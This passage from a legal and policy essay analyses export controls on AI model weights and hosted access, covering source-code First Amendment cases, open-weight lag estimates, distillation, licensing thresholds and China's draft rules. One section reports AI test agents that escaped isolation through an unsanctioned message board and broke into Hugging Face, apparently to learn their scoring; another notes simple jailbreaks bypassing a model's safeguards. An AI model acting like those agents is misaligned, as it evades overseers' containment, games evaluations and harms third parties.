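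This method depends on chips leaving the United States. No chip is exported when a Chinese company rents chips in Virginia, so the Remote Access Security Act would still add coverage. The rule also does not cover hosted American models, because a customer in Shanghai who opens an account with an American AI company is buying a model's answers rather than computing power to train one.

The gap is smaller under the ITAR, because a defense service can need approval even if nothing is exported. If the State Department put a hosted model on the munitions list, a company that helped a foreign customer use it would probably need authorization even though the weights never moved. It is less clear whether a model's automatic answer counts as the company's assistance if no employee knows about the request.

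### Published information

A developer can remove most of its own technology and software from Commerce's control, without asking permission, by posting it on an open website with no restrictions on further distribution. Anyone can then download it, including a company in an embargoed country.

The Biden administration's export control entry for AI model weights excluded published weights, but WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) warned that whether an open-weight model qualified as published would depend on its license terms. A developer that lets people download a model but forbids them to pass it on may not have "published" it in the legal sense. The entry also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, because controlling weights no better than those already online would achieve little.

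Open weights have also had political support. In August 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted the United States to export open-weight models, according to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025). He contrasted the Trump administration's approach with a debate in Washington a year earlier about banning such models.

Harvard Law Review suggests the publication exclusion might also have protected Anthropic in June 2026, because so many people could use its models. But Anthropic had not made the weights available to anyone. The journal argues elsewhere that customers don't receive the model when they use it. If so, giving them access can't have published it either.

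The ITAR's narrower exclusion covers bookstores, libraries, patents, and open conferences held in the United States, but it does not mention websites. The State Department has taken the position that people need approval before putting controlled technical data online. In 2015 it proposed writing that requirement explicitly into the ITAR but never adopted the proposal. If State put a model's weights on the munitions list, posting them online would not exempt the developer from the ITAR and might be a crime.

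Commerce can narrow its own exclusion for published material, and it has done so twice. It kept control of published encryption code after 1996, and in 2020 it removed computer files used to produce guns from the exclusion.

### The source code cases

Four disputes explain how courts have treated controls on publishing code and technical files.

| Case | What the plaintiff wanted to share | Main ruling | How it ended |
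|---|---|---|---|
| *Karn v. Department of State* | A disk of encryption code | In 1996, a trial court upheld the control | An appeals court sent it back in 1997 because encryption had moved to Commerce |
| *Bernstein v. United States* | An encryption program and a paper about it | In 1999, an appeals panel found the licensing rules unconstitutional | The court withdrew the opinion that September, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 |
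| *Junger v. Daley* | Encryption programs for a law course | In 2000, an appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code | The court sent it back so that a judge could consider Commerce's new rules |
| *Defense Distributed v. Department of State* | Files for making guns | In 2016, an appeals court refused to suspend the controls | The State Department settled in 2018, and several states then sued |

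Philip Karn's disk contained code from Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography*. The State Department let the book leave the country but classified the disk as a munition. The judge in Karn's lawsuit assumed that the code was speech but found that the government was regulating it for what it could do, not for any ideas it expressed. The control therefore had to pass only intermediate scrutiny, and it did, because it served an important government interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary. No appeals court decided whether that ruling was correct.

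Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share either the source code or the paper that explained it. Rozenshtein recounts in Lawfare that a district court held that both were speech and that the license requirement was a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech before any court has found it unlawful.

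The appeals panel agreed by two votes to one. Commerce controlled encryption by then, and the panel objected that its licensing officials had almost unlimited discretion, that an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the President, and that the applicant could not go to court. The panel limited its ruling to source code and left open whether object code was speech. The court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so the opinion is not precedent, though people often cite it as if it were. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. The trial judge later dismissed the case, after the government said it would not enforce the remaining rules against what Bernstein was doing.

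Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, won the ruling most useful to supporters of free publication, because it is still binding in four states. The appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code even though the code also makes a computer do things. It did not decide whether the export rules were constitutional, and it warned that national security might outweigh Junger's interest in publishing.

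The gun case began in May 2013, when the State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas group, to take down its plans for a 3D-printed plastic pistol. The group sued two years later. The appeals court left the ban in place during the lawsuit without deciding whether the files were speech. It reasoned that the ban would harm Defense Distributed only temporarily, while files posted during the lawsuit would stay online forever, even if the government eventually won.

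After the 2018 settlement, several states persuaded a federal judge in Seattle to keep the files under the State Department's control. The litigation over moving them to Commerce ended with the 2021 ruling that courts could not review their removal from the munitions list. Meanwhile, Commerce had written a rule for them. If software or technology for making a gun, or its frame or receiver, is ready to load into a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool, it remains under the EAR even after someone posts it online. A written explanation of how the gun works can still qualify as published and so fall outside the EAR.

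The gun rule is probably the closest precedent for controlling open weights. Commerce could likewise decide that weights above a certain threshold stay under the EAR even if the developer posts them. The rule does not settle whether that would be constitutional, because the courts never reached the question.

### Are weights like source code?

Courts have protected source code largely because programmers use it to communicate. The *Bernstein* panel compared it to a mathematician's equations, and the *Junger* court compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

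Weights fit these comparisons poorly. They are billions of numbers produced by training, and an engineer cannot tell from reading them what the model will say. Rozenshtein argues that this makes them instructions for a machine, unlike the source code in *Bernstein*.

Human readability can't be the whole test, however, because the First Amendment protects a song even when it is stored as a digital file whose numbers nobody reads. A better distinction may be that the file plays something a musician composed, while a model generates answers to whatever its users ask. Salib (2024) similarly argues that a model's answers are neither the developer's speech nor the user's, because neither decided what the model would write. Salib would still give the answers some protection, since courts apply a lighter First Amendment review to laws that burden speech by regulating the tools people use for it.

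Another Lawfare essay takes the opposing view that language models are themselves "pure speech" because people make them out of human expression, though it concedes that this is contestable. If courts accepted this view, a control on weights would face strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test for a law to pass.

*Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) defends a model's answers on two other grounds: Americans have a right to receive information from any source, and developers make editorial choices when they select training data and decide what a model should refuse to do. These arguments apply better to hosted access than to published weights. When Anthropic shut down its models in June 2026, Americans lost access to answers they arguably had a right to receive.

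Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a middle position. It also denies that a model's answers are messages from one human to another, but accepts that some laws on AI systems and their weights could be unconstitutional.

A developer might do best to argue, more modestly, that researchers publish weights partly so that others can check their results and build on them, much as Bernstein wanted to share a program with other cryptographers. A court could protect that exchange without treating every number in the file as speech. It could still uphold a narrow control, as the judge did in *Karn*.

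A ban on sending weights abroad would raise a First Amendment issue even if the government meant to restrict only foreigners. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations abroad have no First Amendment rights, but an American who posts weights online has them. Since nobody can reliably post a file for Americans alone, the ban would in practice prohibit Americans from publishing weights.

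### Designing a license that could survive in court

*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. This is a sensible precaution for the government, because courts could strike down a system without those protections if they later decide that weights are speech.

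The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor must quickly either approve the film or go to court to stop it, and must prove in court that the film is unprotected. The *Bernstein* panel relied on these requirements when it rejected Commerce's encryption rules.

Under such a system for weights, Commerce might publish a threshold so that developers knew which models needed approval. A developer would submit its model, and officials would have a fixed period, say 30 days, to test it. To block publication, they would have to show a judge evidence of a specific danger. Otherwise the developer could publish.

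Current law offers much less than this. The 30-day target for Commerce licenses is not binding, and the 2018 act restricts court review, so Congress would probably have to amend the act. The June 2026 letter would not have met these standards either, because it gave no threshold that other developers could check and set no deadline for a licensing decision.

The choice of threshold would affect how strictly a court reviewed the system. The Supreme Court is less demanding about permits that don't depend on what people say. Clear standards and access to the courts can be enough for those permits, and the government need not start the lawsuit. A limit on training compute would probably qualify for this less demanding review. A limit based on whether a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus would match the danger better, but a developer could argue that it regulates content.

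Timing would also be a problem. If a judge let a developer publish weights while the case continued, the publication could not be undone later, which was the appeals court's concern in *Defense Distributed*. Judges might therefore keep weights private during a lawsuit even if the developer had a good case. A developer whose model would be outdated in a few months could win in court and still lose most of the value of publishing.

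### Where controls can act after publication

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still reduce the risks if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

Existing rules cover several things besides the weights that a foreign group might need. Suppose a Chinese company downloads an American open-weight model and wants to adapt it for designing missiles. The EAR no longer cover its copy. But the company still needs computers, and the November rule restricts its access to large numbers of advanced chips, whether it buys them or rents them abroad. If it hires an American engineer to help, the engineer needs a license under the restrictions on supporting missile programs. Any nonpublic technical data the engineer supplies could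 also be controlled.

Export controls can also still apply to improvements to the model. If an American company fine-tunes the public weights and keeps the new version private, that version has not been published, so Commerce can require a license to export it.

These controls work best against a project that needs many chips or outside experts. They would do little to stop a small group that runs the model on computers it already owns. Only a control imposed before publication could have been effective against that group.

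## How do frontier models compare with the earlier technologies?

Frontier models in late 2026 have a large civilian market, their foreign competitors are only months behind, and their developers have influence in Washington. Commercial encryption was in a similar position when the government relaxed its export rules in 2000. But models have never been on the munitions list, so no company is lobbying to remove them. Officials also have not found a reliable way to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones.

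### How far behind are foreign models?

The best evidence on foreign availability is how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese and anyone can download them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put models on a common index and looked for the date when a publicly available closed model first matched each open one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page tracks the same gap for general ability. For hacking skills, there are separate estimates from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

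| Estimate | Models compared with the closed frontier | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, general ability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | China's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | China's GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, general ability | 93 days |
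| Raschka, December 3, 2026 | Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, general ability | 177 days |

It isn't clear that the gap is closing. The lag on hacking had narrowed by July from the 6 to 10 months that AISI measured through most of 2025. But Epoch AI's estimate of the lag in general ability was about three months in October 2025 and slightly more in May 2026. Raschka's figure also depends on the date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, published the weights on November 4, and the lag has grown by a day every day since.

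The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests but 4 to 6 months on public ones, possibly because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen. All these comparisons leave out models that the American companies have not released.

A foreign customer can therefore get a substitute for an American model, but usually one that matches an older version. That is good enough for many purposes, and it may be good enough for attackers. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 could build complete software attacks on its own, five months after Anthropic announced the first model able to do so. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of the paper's simulated tests. The researchers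 work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but Commerce's testing center judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

Uren (2026) went too far in arguing in Lawfare in June that open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Anthropic's Mythos moot, because a five-month delay can be valuable. During its limited release, the earlier Mythos Preview helped trusted defenders find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Officials had hoped the encryption controls would provide the same kind of delay.

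### The dispute over distillation

How long American controls could preserve this lead depends partly on why Chinese models are so close. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web. Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is common and not illegal in itself, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models.

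*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (Reuters, 2026) reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. An unnamed American official told Reuters that the US government considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

If the official is right, the foreign competition depends on access to American models, and restricting that access could widen the gap. If Chinese companies would have come nearly as close through their own research, the main effect of the restriction would be fewer customers for American companies. A lag of a few months fits either explanation. It leaves time to collect a new model's answers and train on them, but a capable competitor with fewer chips would also be expected to lag by about that much.

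### The civilian market

*Are open models catching up*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put Anthropic's annualized revenue above $65 billion in August 2026. A securities filing supports that figure. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. By comparison, the satellite exports that Commerce licensed in all of fiscal 1999 were worth $7.6 billion.

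Anthropic's totals include American customers, so they don't measure exports. The June 2026 shutdown gives a rough idea of how much foreigners rely on the models, since it disrupted a company's Canadian staff and alarmed European lawmakers within days. Foreign customers do have alternatives. SemiAnalysis found that open models can do many of the same tasks, and Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charged half as much as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 5.5.

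### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious AI incident so far happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

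OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On November 16, California sued the company, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). In September, the White House and AI companies had signed the Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. On December 3, the White House said six companies, including OpenAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. It isn't clear how much the break-in influenced the accord.

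Satellites went back under State Department control because of a scandal over American engineers helping a rival's rocket program. Stricter export licensing was an obvious remedy for that. In the Hugging Face incident, by contrast, an American company lost control of its agents during its own test. An export license would not have prevented this, because no foreign customer was involved.

The June controls on Anthropic came closer to the satellite pattern. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* cites a Semafor report that officials acted partly because they suspected a group linked to China had gained access to the model. Semafor's report relied on a single unnamed source, and Anthropic did not mention the suspicion in its statement. If the government confirmed similar access to a later model, Congress would have a much stronger reason to act than Hugging Face gave it.

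### Who could decide, and what the companies want

The executive branch has more freedom over AI models than it had over satellites after 1998, because no statute determines whether the models fall under munitions or commercial controls. The White House has favored voluntary agreements, but it allowed the June controls on Anthropic. A President could decide which controls apply as quickly as Clinton did in 1996, and a successor could reverse that decision just as quickly.

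The industry is less united than the satellite and software companies were in the 1990s. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to be able to block a model after an outside assessment, but only for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Developers that sell closed models also have a commercial reason to worry about free ones. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warning that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".

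Amazon has invested in Anthropic, its researchers prompted the June controls, and in December it published its own open-weight model, Ergo. With such mixed interests, the companies are unlikely to campaign for a single set of export rules, although most would probably oppose controlling models as munitions.

### Which limit could a control use?

The supercomputer limits failed mainly because ordinary computers kept exceeding them. A limit for AI models has to allow for faster hardware, and also for the new methods developers keep finding to get the same ability from less computation. Governments have tried or proposed four kinds of test.

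| Test | Where it appears | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The rescinded US entry for weights; China's draft rules | A developer can estimate it before training starts | Misses smaller models that learn from larger ones |
| Parameter count | China's draft rules | Easy to check | Says little about ability |
| World ranking | China's draft rules | Keeps up with the frontier | Changes when competitors release models |
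| Tested capability | The June 2026 US executive order | Measures the danger most directly | Depends on how hard the testers try |

China's draft uses a limit of two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but ranks among the ten best models in the world, according to a Chinese magazine article, *China's "AI Ban" Shakes the World* (Rong, 2026). A test based on ranking covers such models, but the result depends on which ranking is used. In October, one index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis placed Kimi K3.1 Pro ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, while the two were level on the firm's other index, which Raschka used.

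Testing for dangerous abilities would make the most sense if officials could do it reliably. They would also have to decide whether to test a model with its safeguards on. Safeguards matter for hosted access because customers can't remove them and can only try to get around them. Anyone with the weights can retrain the model to drop its safeguards, so a test for exporting weights should probably assume the user has done so. The American test is also classified, which makes it harder for companies to cheat but keeps them from knowing in advance how their models will do.

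### Two models on either side of the line

Training compute is a less precise measure than it looks. Researchers usually estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters the model uses at each step by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six, the number of operations each parameter needs per token.

- Model A uses 500 billion parameters, so its training takes 6 × 500 billion × 40 trillion, or 1.2 × 10^26 operations.
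- Model B uses 400 billion, so its training takes 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

Under a limit of 10^26 operations, only the first company needs a license to send its weights abroad, although the two models are probably close in ability.

Now the second company buys access to Model A, collects a trillion tokens of its answers on hacking and trains Model B on them. This adds 2.4 × 10^24 operations, for a total of 9.84 × 10^25. Model B would still be under the limit even if the regulator also counted the roughly 10^24 operations that Model A used to write the answers. Yet Model B may now be nearly as good at hacking as Model A, which is controlled. To close this loophole, a regulator would have to count some of the computation used to train Model A, and the second company may not know how much that was.

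Extra computation at the time of use can have a similar effect. Suppose Model B writes a working attack on a program in only one out of 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, 300 of them give about a 95 percent chance of at least one success. At 20,000 tokens per attempt, they would take about 5 × 10^18 operations in total, roughly a twenty-millionth of the number used to train the model. None of these operations count toward a limit on training.

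This works best when the user can quickly check each result, for example by running the attack on a test computer. It would help much less with designing a pathogen, where each check could take weeks in a laboratory. A persistent attacker may need little money. In Epoch AI's test, GLM-5.3 studied security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users, and turned them into working attacks on six versions of Firefox for roughly $1,000 each.

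### China's Announcement No. 48

China has gone further than any other government in drafting export rules for AI models. On October 16, 2026, its commerce and science ministries published *Announcement No. 48* (Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology, 2026). The announcement did two things, which news reports often treated as one.

| | Draft catalogue | Registration duty |
|---|---|---|
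| Status | A proposal, open for comment until November 15 | In force since October 16 |
| What an exporter must do | Obtain a license, or not export at all | Register the transaction before exporting |
| How long it lasts | Indefinitely, once final | Until the revised catalogue takes effect |

The draft would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted technology exports. Of these, 23 involve AI, and the others are in biomedicine and solar power. The Commerce Ministry explains in CCTV News' *Commerce Ministry Spokesperson Answers Questions* (2026) that China would ban exports of 14 technologies, including AI that writes and mutates malicious code, and restrict 26, including AI that helps find software vulnerabilities.

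Rong reports that the draft would restrict the core technology of a large model if it meets any one of these tests:

- at least 10^26 operations in training
- at least two trillion parameters
- a place among the world's ten most capable models

The draft has separate tests based on training data. It would restrict the export of models that provide services after training on what China classifies as "important data", and ban the export of models trained on more sensitive "core data". For agents, the draft relies more on measured performance. One test covers planning technology that can break a job into at least 20 steps, with at least 80 percent accuracy in dividing up the work and a 90 percent success rate on the steps.

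The draft treats hosted access and weights in almost the opposite way from Commerce's June letter to Anthropic. Suppose a Chinese company has a closed model with more than two trillion parameters, as Baidu does with ERNIE 5.0. The company would need a license to install a copy on a Singaporean bank's servers, but it could qualify for an automatic license to install the copy on its own cloud servers in Singapore. The rules on large models would not apply if the bank only sent questions to the model through an app or a programming interface.

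The draft would also leave open-weight models largely unrestricted. It excludes technology that is already public, and Caixin's *China Restricts or Bans Exports of 40 Technologies* (2026) reports that future open releases could receive automatic licenses. So the draft would do little to reduce the foreign supply of Chinese models, at least while officials approve those licenses automatically. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the draft came out and published the weights during the comment period.

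The registration duty already applies to companies that transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control. It also covers deals that had begun but not finished by October 16. Exporters have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list and report the buyer, destination, intended use and expected price. The ministries didn't say that open publication requires registration, although an open license arguably authorizes use abroad.

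The spokesperson described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) presents it as part of China's competition with Washington. Rong traces the revision partly to Manus, an AI agent whose developers moved from China to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell their company to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. The registration triggers fit Rong's explanation well because they focus on ownership and control rather than ordinary customers.

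China also has two systems of export control, but it divides them differently from the United States. According to *AI Companies Going Abroad (Part 3)*, by lawyers at the firm Han Kun (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the technology catalogue only partly overlaps with a separate law on dual-use and other sensitive items, so an AI company may have to check both.

### Europe, Britain and the Wassenaar Arrangement

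American allies have so far controlled the hardware around AI but not the models. Britain in 2024 and the European Union in 2025 added quantum computers and some semiconductor technology to their export lists, but neither added model weights. The EU's AI Act sets a lower training compute threshold of 10^25 operations, but uses it to decide which developers have extra safety duties inside the EU, not to require export licenses.

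The Wassenaar Arrangement has no entry for general-purpose models. Its members act by consensus and include Russia, so a common control looks unlikely for now. If the United States required a license to export model weights, it would be alone among its allies, and a French company with a comparable model could sell it under looser rules.

### Where there is no close precedent

Frontier models have changed faster than any of the earlier technologies. Even the supercomputer limits doubled only about every ten months. Amazon published Ergo, an open-weight model with the same general score as Fable 5, 175 days after Fable 5's release. The 2025 revision of the munitions list took 240 days to come into effect. If a control on AI models took that long, it could describe a model that anyone can download by the time it applies, although a matching general score doesn't prove equal skill at hacking.

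Frontier models, like encryption software, can be copied almost for free. But a few good programmers could also write encryption software from scratch, whereas creating a frontier model takes enormous computing power. Shen (2026) reports in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety in Silicon Valley* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte each, that is 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A single theft of a model that size could therefore give the thief most of what its developer paid for.

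A foreign government or company that obtained a model's weights would still need many chips to offer the model to millions of people. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. About 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. An attacker with one target, however, needs far fewer chips.

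The third difference is that people can use a model without receiving it. Mayer Brown called it unprecedented for the government to extend export controls to AI model access. In the earlier disputes, officials mainly tried to stop foreigners from obtaining equipment, software or know-how, and they had few ways to get an item back once it had left the country. A company that hosts a model can watch how customers use it, refuse particular requests and cut off an account. Anthropic cut off every customer this way in June.
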